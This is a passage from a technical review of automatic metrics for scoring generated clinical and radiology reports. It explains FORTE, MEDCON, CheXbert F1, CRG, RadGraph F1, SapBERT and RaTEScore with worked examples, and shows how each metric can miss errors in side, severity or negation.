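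However, the four categories remain unconnected. If the reference is "moderate frontal haemorrhage, mild occipital swelling" and the candidate is "mild frontal haemorrhage, moderate occipital swelling", every keyword matches although both severities are wrong. The published list also has no keywords for left and right, and keyword matching cannot compare measurements such as the thickness of a haemorrhage.

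Li, Chang and colleagues recommend deleting negative statements before scoring because they caused large errors. BrainGPT's reports listed many absent findings that radiologists had not thought worth mentioning, and the keywords in those sentences counted as false positives. After the deletion, the average FORTE score of the best BrainGPT model rose from 0.576 to 0.710. The effect was even larger when they checked generated reports against radiologists' labels for 133 scans from CQ500, a public collection of head CTs. Measured accuracy for midline shift (displacement of the brain to one side) rose from 0.35–0.38 to 0.86–0.91, depending on the model. The reports were otherwise unchanged, so most of the apparent errors must have come from statements such as "no midline shift".

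Deleting denials also stops a candidate from earning credit for a reversed finding. If the reference reports a haemorrhage and the candidate contains "no haemorrhage", the deletion leaves nothing in the candidate to match. But FORTE then scores a wrong denial the same as an omission, and a clinician may find the wrong denial more misleading.

The evidence that FORTE measures clinical quality is weak. Li, Chang and colleagues found that its scores correlated weakly with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L (Pearson's r below 0.5), while those metrics correlated strongly with one another (above 0.7). They take this as a sign that FORTE covers aspects of disease that the others miss. A bad metric would also correlate weakly with BLEU, though, so the result cannot show that FORTE is better. The study's eleven physicians guessed whether a person or a program had written each report, so their answers can't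 validate the scores.

Generators given clinical instructions also scored higher on FORTE. The highest-scoring generator (average 0.576) had a prompt that named FORTE's four categories and gave sample keywords for each. A generator given a clinical template instead scored almost the same (0.573), so the named categories and keywords probably do not explain the whole advantage over the generator given plain instructions (0.474). Still, a fair test would use reports from systems that had not been given the categories.

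Researchers have since used FORTE for other scans. *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to liver and gallbladder reports. The paper's best generator reached an average FORTE F1 of 0.656 on data from the hospital where it was trained. It also scored highest on BLEU, ROUGE-L and DocLens, a metric that uses a language model, so FORTE did not change which system ranked first.

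### Tests against human judgement

Ben Abacha and colleagues ran what is still the most detailed test of medical knowledge in metrics for clinical notes, comparing 21 metrics on seven datasets. The datasets are 400 short summaries of medical conversations, 182 generated impressions from radiology reports, 54 longer consultation notes, and four large collections of single sections from consultation notes.

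For the first three datasets, annotators with medical training worked fact by fact. They broke both texts into statements of the form subject, predicate and object, and consulted the source where necessary. Each candidate fact was correct, incorrect (a wrong dose or age, for example) or hallucinated, meaning that the source did not support it. The annotators also counted medical facts that the candidate omitted. This gave four rates:

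- factual precision = correct facts / facts in the candidate
- factual recall = correct facts / facts in the reference
- hallucination rate = hallucinated facts / facts in the candidate
- omission rate = omitted facts / facts in the reference

The overall score is (2F − H − O) / 4, where F is the factual F1 computed from precision and recall, H is the hallucination rate, and O is the omission rate. For the four collections of sections, annotators only highlighted wrong or missing phrases, which is quicker but counts a repeated error more than once.

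Ben Abacha and colleagues added medical knowledge to metrics in several ways. MedBERTScore and MedBARTScore double the weight of words that have a medical meaning in the UMLS. ClinicalBLEURT is BLEURT trained further on graded clinical notes. MIST is closer to MEDCON because it finds UMLS concepts in both texts, but it compares vectors learned from the relations between concepts instead of requiring identical identifiers. Each candidate concept receives its highest cosine similarity to any reference concept, so matching "diabetes" with "type 2 diabetes" should receive most of the credit. MIST adds up these similarities and divides by the number of reference concepts. MIST-Comb2 puts MIST, BLEURT and the recall version of ROUGE-1 on a common scale and averages them.

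The table gives average Pearson correlations with the annotators' scores. Good metrics have negative correlations with hallucinations and omissions.

| Metric | Medical knowledge | Factual F1 | Hallucinations | Omissions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | No | 0.63 | −0.20 | −0.46 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore recall | No | 0.65 | −0.19 | −0.47 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore precision | No | 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0.28 |
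| MedBERTScore precision | Yes | 0.20 | −0.32 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| BARTScore | No | 0.31 | −0.37 | −0.29 | 0.32 |
| MedBARTScore | Yes | 0.29 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 0.31 |
| BLEURT | No | 0.56 | −0.25 | −0.44 | 0.45 |
| ClinicalBLEURT | Yes | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| MIST | Yes | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.28 | 0.31 |
| MIST-Comb2 | Partly | 0.66 | −0.18 | −0.46 | 0.49 |

On average, medical knowledge did not help. Doubling the weight of medical words changed the correlations by a few hundredths, in either direction. MIST was clearly weaker than simple word recall, and its correlation with hallucinations was practically zero because, under its formula, an invented concept adds to the total and can hardly lower the score. The combined metric only equalled BERTScore recall.

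MIST did better on the radiology impressions than on average. There it had the highest correlation with factual F1 of all the metrics, 0.66 against 0.58 for BERTScore recall. Impressions are short and dense with standard terms, which should suit a concept dictionary. But even on impressions, MIST's correlation with the overall score (0.49) was slightly lower than BERTScore recall's (0.53).

Ben Abacha and colleagues note that the reference notes in five of the seven datasets began as drafts by summarisation models, so they are likely to share wording with the candidates. This favours ROUGE, and on the 54 longer notes MIST's correlation with factual F1 fell to 0.31 while ROUGE-L recall reached 0.79. They also chose the 21 metrics from more than 50 for their correlation with human judgement on some of the same datasets, so the selected metrics, including the new ones, probably look better than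 they would on fresh data.

MEDCON was not one of the 21, and Moramarco and colleagues did not test it either. Their comparison did include a metric that matched SNOMED CT concepts, which predicted editing time no better than counting shared words did. Together, the two studies suggest that concept matching alone is a poor guide to the quality of consultation notes. The DocLens paper does compare its metric with MEDCON.

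Later studies have mostly turned to language-model judges. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on answers to patients' medical questions in English and Chinese, using 16,041 expert ratings. The metrics included BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEURT and four language-model judges, but not MEDCON. On the English questions about wounds, Kendall's tau with the experts' overall rating was 0.10 for ROUGE-L, at most 0.18 for BERTScore and 0.36 for GPT-4o. On general health questions, BERTScore reached up to 0.38, the same as GPT-4o.

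The same study shows how much correct answers can differ. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues had three doctors' answers to each wound question, and scored one of them against the other two. Its ROUGE-L was 0.44 in English, while an answer by GPT-4o scored 0.45 against all three. Experts, however, preferred the doctors' answers, scoring them 0.98 and GPT-4o's 0.86. The ROUGE-L comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because an answer is more likely to resemble one of three references than one of two. MEDCON would face the same difficulty, since two doctors who recommend different but equally suitable treatments name different concepts. Some answers are also very short, and one that reads only "Consider Plantar wart" gives a concept metric almost nothing to compare.

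*MORQA*'s results concern individual answers, but older metrics may be more useful for ranking whole systems. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) examines answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay and argues that automatic text and semantic metrics allow quick benchmarking, even though human raters disagree considerably on some aspects.

*MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, uses a jury of language models to score generated ACI-BENCH notes, which MEDCON was designed to evaluate. *MedHELM* checked the jury against ratings by 20 clinicians on ACI-BENCH and on a set of patient questions. It kept ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary metrics because of their limited agreement with clinical judgement.

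### MEDCON in shared tasks

Competitions have kept MEDCON in use. Yim and colleagues first reported MEDCON scores on test notes from two 2023 competitions, MEDIQA-Chat and MEDIQA-SUM. In 2024, the organisers of "Discharge Me!" ranked generated discharge summaries by the unweighted average of eight metrics, including MEDCON. As one of eight, MEDCON could influence the ranking only modestly, and four of the other seven metrics were versions of BLEU and ROUGE.

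Damm, Pakull and colleagues (2024), the winning team, describe their system in *WisPerMed at "Discharge Me!"*. They had several models write each section, then chose one version without seeing the reference by scoring each against the rest of the patient's discharge summary. On validation data, MEDCON and METEOR calculated this way correlated most strongly with the competition's overall score, so the team's first rule chose the version with the highest average of the two. This rule did not beat the individual fine-tuned models. A second rule, which gave a fifth of the weight to a readability formula, reached an overall score of 0.311, higher than any single model.

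The rule that won the competition, with 0.332, went through the models from best to worst and took the first version with 100 to 180 words, without using medical content. Long outputs had tended to end in repetition or invented details, which this rule mostly avoided. It also produced a higher MEDCON score against the real references than the rule that selected texts by MEDCON. Part of the reason is that a discharge summary contains many concepts that do not belong in the section being written, so a text can overlap more with the full record and less with what the clinician wrote.

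## Matching fixed diagnoses, entities and relations in radiology reports

MEDCON gives full credit for a reversed finding, and neither MEDCON nor FORTE connects a finding with its side or severity. Radiology researchers widely use two alternatives that record whether a finding is present or absent. The first is a diagnosis list, which reduces each report to a few standard findings. It works with almost any wording but covers few findings and no details. The second is an entity graph, which keeps the report's own words and adds the relations between them. It covers most of the report but allows hardly any change of wording.

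### From a report to 14 labels

The usual list comes from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, wanted to train programs to read the images. For this they needed to know what each image showed, and they extracted that from the radiologists' reports. After a radiologist had reviewed 1,000 reports, they settled on 14 labels that were common and clinically relevant:

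- abnormalities of the heart and central chest: cardiomegaly, enlarged cardiomediastinum
- abnormalities of the lung: opacity, lesion, oedema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- abnormalities around the lung: pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormality
- fracture
- support devices, such as tubes and lines
- no finding

The labelling program applies hand-written rules in three stages:

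1. It searches the Impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled for each label.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain from the grammar of the sentence. Some uncertainty rules come before the negation rules, because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise match the pattern "exclude X" and count as a denial.
3. It combines the mentions into one value per label. A single positive mention makes the label positive. Without one, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if all mentions are negative, the label is negative. A label with no mention stays blank.

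Rules fail on wordings that nobody anticipated. For example, CheXpert marked the fracture in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced the rules with a BERT language model. They trained it first on CheXpert's labels, then on a small set of reports labelled by radiologists, along with copies translated into German and back to vary the wording. CheXbert recognises a "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, which the rules missed. It also marks cardiomegaly as negative in "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range", where the rules marked it as positive.

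On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert's average F1 against a radiologist's labels was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for a rule-based labeller and 0.805 for a second radiologist. CheXbert's F1 varied widely by label, from 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.928 for pneumothorax to 0.664 for lung lesions and 0.534 for other pleural abnormalities. Accuracy can also vary between hospitals. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, CheXbert's performance varied on a new dataset, so the developers built another labeller from a large language model.

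### CheXbert F1

The figures above measure how well CheXbert labels a report. The metric called CheXbert F1 instead measures how well CheXbert's labels for a candidate report agree with its labels for the reference.

The calculation varies from study to study, as *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* points out. Some studies use all 14 labels, and others use only atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. The choice can change the score considerably. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) report 62.2% for their best generator on the five labels and 56.0% when they include all abnormalities. The five labels also exclude pneumothorax, so a score based on them does not penalise a generator for missing a collapsed lung.

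Studies also differ in how they average F1 across labels. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all labels before calculating F1, so common findings dominate. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each label and takes the mean, so a rare finding has as much weight as a common one.

Uncertain labels are a further problem because F1 is calculated from yes-or-no labels. In CheXpert's reports, pneumonia is labelled positive in 2.4% of studies and uncertain in 8.3%, so counting uncertain labels as positive would more than quadruple the number of pneumonia-positive studies.

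### Details and findings outside the list

The labels contain no size, side, severity or change over time. In the following example, the candidate is wrong about all three findings:

| Reference | Candidate | Label in both texts |
|---|---|---|
| Large left pneumothorax | Tiny right pneumothorax | Pneumothorax: positive |
| Small pleural effusion, unchanged | Large pleural effusion, increasing | Pleural effusion: positive |
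| 3-cm lung mass | 8-cm lung mass | Lung lesion: positive |

All the labels agree, so CheXbert F1 is 1.00, but a doctor who acted on the candidate report could put a chest drain into the wrong side.

ReXVal shows the same weakness in real reports. The radiologists found an average of 0.227 wrong locations per report in the candidates selected by CheXbert's labels, and 0.113 in those selected by BLEU. BLEU's matching of word sequences is crude, but a sequence such as "left lower lobe" includes the location.

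Findings that are not on the list get no label of their own. A sample report from Irvin and colleagues ends with "mild degenerative changes in the lumbar spine and old right rib fractures", and CheXpert extracts only a positive label for fracture from this phrase. Air under the diaphragm, which can be a sign of a perforated bowel, also has no label. If it were the only abnormality in a report, CheXpert's rules would label the report "no finding", because none of the listed diseases is positive or uncertain. CheXbert can leave "no finding" blank in such a case, which suggests some other condition without identifying it.

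The gap is larger for CT, where reports are longer and more detailed. CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans, has 18 labels. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026) broke chest CT reports into statements about an organ and a finding, and found 5,981 different organ-finding names. Many of these must be synonyms or rare findings, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but 18 labels clearly leave out most of what radiologists write.

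### CRG

CRG keeps CT-RATE's list but changes how much each hit and miss counts. *CRG Score* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2025) makes this change because most labels are negative. In CT-RATE's validation set, only 10,535 of 54,702 labels (19%) are positive, so a program that called every scan normal would be right on 81% of labels.

CRG ignores true negatives. Let T be the total number of labels in the test set and A the number that are positive in the references. A generator's raw score is

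s = w × (TP − FN) − FP, where w = (T − A) / (2A)

Hamamci and colleagues derived w from two conditions. Finding an abnormality must earn as much as missing one costs, and an empty report must score the same as one that lists every abnormality. They then rescale s using the highest possible score, S = w × A:

CRG = S / (2S − s)

A perfect generator has a CRG score of 1, while one that always reports nothing or always reports everything scores 1/3. A generator that gets every label wrong scores 0.20.

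On CT-RATE, w is about 2.1, so a missed abnormality is penalized about as much as two false alarms. The generator CT-CHAT found 2,224 abnormalities, missed 8,311 and raised 3,081 false alarms, which gives s ≈ −15,840. With S ≈ 22,080, CRG is 22,080 / (44,160 + 15,840) = 0.368. The table shows all four generators that Hamamci and colleagues tested, with the F1 column and the last row calculated from their counts.

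| Generator | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 (pooled) | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 2,224 | 8,311 | 3,081 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.368 |
| CT2Rep | 1,561 | 8,974 | 1,804 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.359 |
| Merlin | 1,504 | 9,031 | 2,694 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.352 |
| RadFM | 550 | 9,985 | 1,766 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.335 |
| Always normal | 0 | 10,535 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.333 |

CRG is better than accuracy, which makes the useless last row look as good as the real generators. However, ordinary F1 also ignores true negatives, and when calculated from the pooled counts, it ranks the generators in the same order as CRG.

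CRG sets one weight from how common abnormalities are overall, so a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) counts as much as a lung nodule. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* instead gives rarer findings more weight in its CheXbert reward. CRG's weight also changes with the test set. If 40% of labels were positive, w would be 0.75, and a false alarm would lower the score more than a missed abnormality. Scores from hospitals with different patients are therefore not comparable.

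Hamamci and colleagues suggest extending CRG beyond a list of diagnoses by adding a second set of labels for the type and location of a finding, such as consolidation in the left lung, and averaging the scores from the two sets. They had not tested this, and their results use only the 18 yes-or-no labels.

There is also some evidence against using CRG to score single reports. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) asked clinical experts to rate 175 generated chest CT reports on which eight metrics had disagreed most. CRG hardly changes when a program rephrases a report, but it correlated negatively with the experts' ratings, while RadGraph F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.53. This may not be a fair test of CRG, because Sharma and colleagues scored each patient separately and CRG is meant for a whole test set. For a patient with none of the 18 abnormalities, A is zero and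 w is undefined.

### RadGraph's entities and relations

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, considered fixed lists too narrow and designed a scheme to capture most of the clinically relevant content of a report's Findings and Impression. It has four types of entity, which are usually single words:

- anatomy, such as "lung"
- an observation that is definitely present
- an observation that is uncertain
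- an observation that is definitely absent

Three kinds of relation connect them:

- "located at" links an observation to a body part.
- "suggestive of" links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it.
- "modify" links a descriptive word to what it describes.

Descriptive words are entities too, so "mild" and "increased" are observations, and "left" is anatomy when it describes a body part.

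Delbrouck and colleagues show the graph of a report that describes an increased opacity in the right lower lobe, which suggests infection, and no pneumothorax. "Increased" modifies "opacity", and "right" and "lower" modify "lobe". "Opacity" is located at "lobe" and suggestive of "infection". "Pneumothorax" is definitely absent and has no relations. The graph has seven entities and five relations. CheXbert would probably reduce the same report to labels for lung opacity, pneumonia and pneumothorax, leaving out the lobe and the increase.

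Jain and colleagues trained a language model on 500 MIMIC-CXR reports that three radiologists had annotated in this way. They tested it on 100 other reports, half of them from Stanford, each annotated independently by two radiologists. The table gives F1 for the model against the radiologists and for the radiologists against each other.

| | MIMIC-CXR | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Entities: model | 0.94 | 0.91 |
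| Entities: radiologists | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Relations: model | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Relations: radiologists | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Relations are harder to label than entities, partly because the scheme leaves room for interpretation. In "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist linked all three descriptive words to "opacity", while the other linked them in a chain. The phrase "right greater than left pleural effusions" has no single correct graph. The model also did worse on uncertain observations, with an F1 of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR, against 0.95 for definitely absent ones.

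The scheme covers far more than a diagnosis list does. The radiologists marked at least one entity in 88% of the sentences in the 500 reports.

### RadGraph F1 and its variants

RadGraph F1 compares the graphs of the reference and the candidate. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, the steps are as follows:

1. Count the matching entities. Two entities match if they have the same text and the same type.
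2. Count the matching relations. Two relations match if they have the same type and their start and end entities match.
3. Calculate F1 separately for entities and relations, and average the two.

With E matching entities, R matching relations, and subscripts for the totals in the reference and the candidate,

RadGraph F1 = ½ × [2E / (E_ref + E_cand) + 2R / (R_ref + R_cand)]

A generator's overall score is the average over all pairs of reports.

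Delbrouck and colleagues define three other scores, which later papers call Simple, Partial and Complete. Each is a single F1 over a list of entities, but they differ in what an entity needs for a match:

| Variant | Requirement for a match |
|---|---|
| Simple | Same text and type |
| Partial | Also, both entities start a relation, or neither does |
| Complete | Also, the relation has the same type and leads to the same entity |

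For its training reward, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning* uses the mean of the three.

### A correct rewording and a wrong side

To see how strict the matching is, suppose the reference is "mild cardiomegaly" and the candidate is "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette". The cardiac silhouette is the outline of the heart on an X-ray. The pair comes from Li and colleagues, who sorted changes to reports into five groups by severity and put this change in the second mildest.

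The reference has two entities, "mild" and "cardiomegaly", both present observations, and one relation, since "mild" modifies "cardiomegaly". The candidate has four entities. "Mild" and "enlargement" are present observations, and "cardiac" and "silhouette" are anatomy. It has three relations:

- "mild" modifies "enlargement"
- "enlargement" is located at "silhouette"
- "cardiac" modifies "silhouette"

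Only "mild" appears in both lists, so entity F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. "Mild" modifies a different word in each text, so no relation matches and relation F1 is 0. RadGraph F1 is the average of the two, 0.17. If the candidate were "heart is mildly enlarged", the score would be 0, because "mild" and "mildly" are different strings.

If the reference is "small left pleural effusion" and the candidate is "small right pleural effusion", each has four entities. Three of them match ("small", "pleural" and "effusion"), so entity F1 is 0.75. Each also has three relations. Two match, because in both texts "small" modifies "effusion" and "effusion" is located at "pleural". The third differs, because "left" modifies "pleural" in the reference and "right" modifies it in the candidate. Relation F1 is therefore 0.67, and RadGraph F1 is 0.71.

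The table adds the other variants and the labels. CheXbert's cardiomegaly label for the reworded phrase is an assumption, based on the same label it gave a similarly worded report in Delbrouck and colleagues' paper.

| Score | Correct rewording (heart) | Wrong side (effusion) |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Simple | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Partial | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.75 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

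CheXbert F1 scores the heart finding correctly, because any wording of cardiomegaly gets the same label. It misses the error in the effusion's side, because its list of diagnoses does not include sides. RadGraph F1 includes sides, so its score for the effusion falls. But it penalizes every wrong word equally, whatever its clinical importance, so a correct rewording, which changes more words than a wrong side does, can lower the score more.

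The ranking is still wrong when one report contains both findings. For the reference "Mild cardiomegaly. Small left pleural effusion.", a correct candidate that rewords the heart finding has a RadGraph F1 of 0.66, while one that copies the heart finding but puts the effusion on the wrong side gets 0.79. Severity errors cause the same problem. Against "mild cardiomegaly", "severe cardiomegaly" scores 0.25, higher than the correct rewording.

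RadGraph F1 handles a direct reversal better than MEDCON does. If the reference has "no pneumothorax" and the candidate has "pneumothorax", the two entities have the same text but different types, so they don't match.

### Links that the score loses

A graph can connect each finding with its side and severity, but RadGraph F1 compares the links one at a time and only by their text. Consider this pair:

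- Reference: "Small left pleural effusion. Large right pleural effusion."
- Candidate: "Large left pleural effusion. Small right pleural effusion."

In both texts, "small" and "large" modify "effusion", "left" and "right" modify "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". Every entity and relation matches, so RadGraph F1 is 1.00, as are Simple, Partial and Complete. The graphs differ, since each has two separate effusions with their own properties, but the score doesn't distinguish between the effusions because both have the text "effusion".

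This weakness can partly hide real errors. Li and colleagues changed "right lower and left upper lobes" to "left lower and right middle lobes", and judged the change more serious than the rewording of cardiomegaly. If each of the four descriptive words modifies "lobes", four of five entities and three of four relations still match, and RadGraph F1 is 0.78.

A metric can also cover a clinical aspect that has little effect on the score. Uncertain observations make up only about 5% of the entities in RadGraph's training reports, so a generator can ignore them and lose little. Delbrouck and colleagues trained a generator with Partial as the reward, combined with BERTScore to stop it from producing strings of keywords. The Simple score rose from 23.0% to 37.1%, but the generator reproduced no uncertain observations correctly. It turned 30% of the words marked uncertain in the references into definite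 statements and omitted the rest.

The same experiments suggest that a stricter match isn't necessarily better. A generator trained on Complete reached a CheXbert F1 of 51.4%, against 62.2% for one trained on Partial. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that Complete is too restrictive. Only 20% of the relations in the Complete-trained generator's reports earned credit under Complete, while 39% of those in the Partial-trained generator's reports earned credit under Partial. Complete therefore gives a generator little reward for being partly right.

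*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports that whole reports from current chest X-ray generators also score low, typically with a RadGraph F1 of 0.15 to 0.49. The paper argues that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, because the program that extracts the graphs makes mistakes. This is only partly true, since an exact copy of the reference would score 1 because the program would make the same mistakes on both texts. A faithful report in different words would score lower, but probably more because of the strict text matching than because of extraction errors.

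### Mapping entities to an ontology first

One fix is to replace each entity's text with a standard concept before matching. The concepts come from an ontology, a structured vocabulary much like the UMLS. HeadCT-ONE, a metric for head CT reports that Acosta, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, does this, and Corbière and colleagues call it "ontology-normalized".

Suppose the reference is "heart is mildly enlarged" and the candidate is "mild enlargement of the heart". Each has three entities and two relations, but only "heart" has identical text, so RadGraph F1 is 0.17. If the ontology maps "mildly" and "mild" to one concept, and "enlarged" and "enlargement" to another, all entities and relations match and the score rises to 1.00.

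"Mild cardiomegaly" is harder to match because one word in one text corresponds to several in the other. If entities are replaced one by one, the score stays at 0.17, because "cardiomegaly" becomes the concept for an enlarged heart and "enlargement" becomes the general concept of enlargement. The metric has to either treat "enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" as one phrase or split "cardiomegaly" into an enlargement located at the heart. If it splits the word and also maps "cardiac silhouette" to the heart, the graphs become identical and the score is 1.00. Head CT reports have similar pairs, such as "ventriculomegaly" and "dilated ventricles".

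The same split also raises the score for confusing "mild cardiomegaly" with "severe cardiomegaly" from 0.25 to 0.58, because the two now share the enlargement, the heart and the relation between them. But the correct rewording now ranks above this error.

The mapping does not fix errors unrelated to wording. "Left" and "right" are separate concepts in any ontology, so the effusion on the wrong side still scores 0.71, and the two effusions with swapped sizes still score 1.00. The breathing tube at 0.9 cm instead of 1 cm still counts as a mismatch. The mapping also cannot recover an entity that the extraction program missed.

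An ontology also has to define which terms are equivalent, and this can depend on the clinical question. An enlarged cardiac silhouette usually means an enlarged heart, but fluid around the heart can look the same on an X-ray. If a metric maps "enlarged cardiac silhouette" and "enlarged heart" to one concept, it correctly ignores a harmless rewording in most reports but misses a change in the diagnosis in a few.

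## Matching by closeness of meaning, and combining several scores

MEDCON and RadGraph F1 give a term full credit or none. A metric can instead give partial credit for closeness of meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of the two terms' embeddings. If the reference has "cardiomegaly" and the candidate has "enlarged heart", the credit might be 0.90 rather than 0, without anyone having to list the two phrases as synonyms.

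The credit depends on what the language model behind the embeddings has learned. Most such models learn by predicting hidden words, so words that fit the same sentences get similar embeddings. This applies to synonyms and equally to "left" and "right".

### SapBERT and the UMLS

The UMLS offers a more direct way to teach a model which terms mean the same thing. Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, found that a model trained on biomedical papers mixed up the names of different concepts. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, is also called HCQ and Plaquenil, and the spelling gives no clue that these are one drug. Their model, SapBERT, continues the training of an existing model as follows:

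1. List pairs of English names that share a UMLS identifier, including trade names of drugs. With at most 50 pairs per concept, this gives 11.8 million pairs.
2. Take 256 pairs at a time, and compare each name's distance to its synonym with its distance to the names of other concepts in the batch.
3. Keep only the hard cases, where the name of another concept is closer than the synonym by a set margin.
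4. Adjust the model so that synonyms move together and different concepts move apart.

Step 3 matters because most pairs are easy and teach the model little. Without it, accuracy at matching social media terms to the right concept fell from 67.2% to 52.3% on one test set.

On AskAPatient, another social media set, SapBERT training raised accuracy from 42.5% to 70.5%. This is promising for consultation notes because MEDCON's dictionary search has difficulty matching patients' own expressions. But SapBERT learns from names without the surrounding sentence, so it cannot determine which meaning of "cold" applies in a note, or whether the patient has a symptom or denies it.

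### A 2024 test on ChatGPT's diagnoses

Croxford, Gao and colleagues tested whether this kind of knowledge brings scores closer to clinicians' ratings in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024). ChatGPT-3.5 read parts of 186 hospital progress notes and listed each patient's likely diagnoses, 768 in total. The reference was the list of diagnoses that annotators had taken from each note's Plan section, which ChatGPT did not see.

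Two senior physicians and two other medical professionals rated the output, after training until their agreement reached a kappa of at least 0.70 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). Each list's score combined how plausible and how specific its diagnoses were and whether any were missing. Croxford and colleagues then correlated these scores with ten metrics:

| Metric | What it compares | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
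|---|---|---|---|
| SapBERT score | BERTScore with SapBERT embeddings | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| UMLS Scorer | Embeddings of the UMLS's network of concepts | 0.137 | 0.097 |
| ROUGE-L | Words in the same order | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| clinicalBERT score | BERTScore, model trained on clinical notes | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| CUI F-score | UMLS identifiers | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| PubMedBERT score | BERTScore, model trained on PubMed abstracts | 0.017 | 0.010 |
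| COMET | Learned translation metric | −0.033 | −0.024 |
| COMET, retrained on this task | Learned metric | −0.077 | −0.052 |
| clinicalBART score | Probability of the candidate given the reference | −0.171 | −0.116 |
| clinicalBLEURT | Learned metric, trained on clinical notes | −0.176 | −0.119 |

None of the metrics aligned well with the clinicians' judgments. The SapBERT score's tau of 0.122 means that, ties aside, it ranked two lists in the same order as the clinicians about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was not significantly better than ROUGE-L.

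Still, the synonym training is probably the main reason for the rise from 0.017 with PubMedBERT to 0.185 with SapBERT, because both scores use the BERTScore method and Liu and colleagues' best SapBERT was PubMedBERT with that training added. The SapBERT score also did better than the CUI F-score, which draws on the same UMLS but counts only identical identifiers as matches.

Part of the misalignment may come from the task. The clinicians rated whether a diagnosis was plausible for the patient, so they could accept one that the Plan section did not mention, but every metric would count it as an error. ChatGPT was also instructed to list direct and indirect differential diagnoses (possible explanations still under consideration), while the reference listed only active problems. Matching by closeness of meaning cannot correct for either difference.

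### How RaTEScore works

RaTEScore applies embeddings to radiology reports and adds a rule for denied findings. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, designed it for many kinds of scan and body part, and it works as follows:

1. Extract the medical entities from both reports and give each one of five types: Anatomy, Abnormality, Disease, Non-Abnormality or Non-Disease. The last two are for things the report denies, so "pneumothorax" in "no pneumothorax" is a Non-Abnormality.
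2. Turn each entity's name into an embedding with BioLORD, a model trained on medical terms and their definitions.
3. For each entity in the candidate, find the reference entity with the highest cosine similarity.
4. If the two have the same type, the credit is the cosine. If the types differ, multiply the cosine by a penalty factor p.
5. Average the credits, with weights that depend on the two types: S = Σ(weight × credit) / Σ(weight).
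6. Swap the two reports and repeat, then take the harmonic mean of the two results, as in F1.

Zhao and colleagues tuned p and the weights to fit radiologists' ratings. The weights let an abnormal finding count for more than a normal one, because a badly worded normal finding rarely harms anyone.

Suppose the reference is "Cardiomegaly. Opacity in the left lower lobe. No pneumothorax." The values here are invented to show the arithmetic. The cosine between "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" is 0.90, and the cosine between "left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe" is 0.95. The penalty factor is 0.4. A pair of body parts or a pair of denied findings has a weight of 0.5, and any other pair has a weight of 1. Each candidate below copies the reference except for one change.

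| Change in the candidate | Heart | Opacity | Lobe | Pneumothorax | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly" | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| "Right lower lobe" for "left lower lobe" | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "Pneumothorax" for "no pneumothorax" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the two pneumothorax entities have the same name but different types, so the credit falls from 1 to 0.40. The pair's weight also rises from 0.5 to 1, giving a score of (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3.5 = 0.83. RaTEScore therefore does better on the two pairs that word overlap scored badly, because it barely penalises the reworded heart finding and clearly penalises the reversed pneumothorax. Zhao and colleagues report that it scored a synonymous version of a report above one with the opposite meaning in 67% of cases, compared with 14% for BERTScore.

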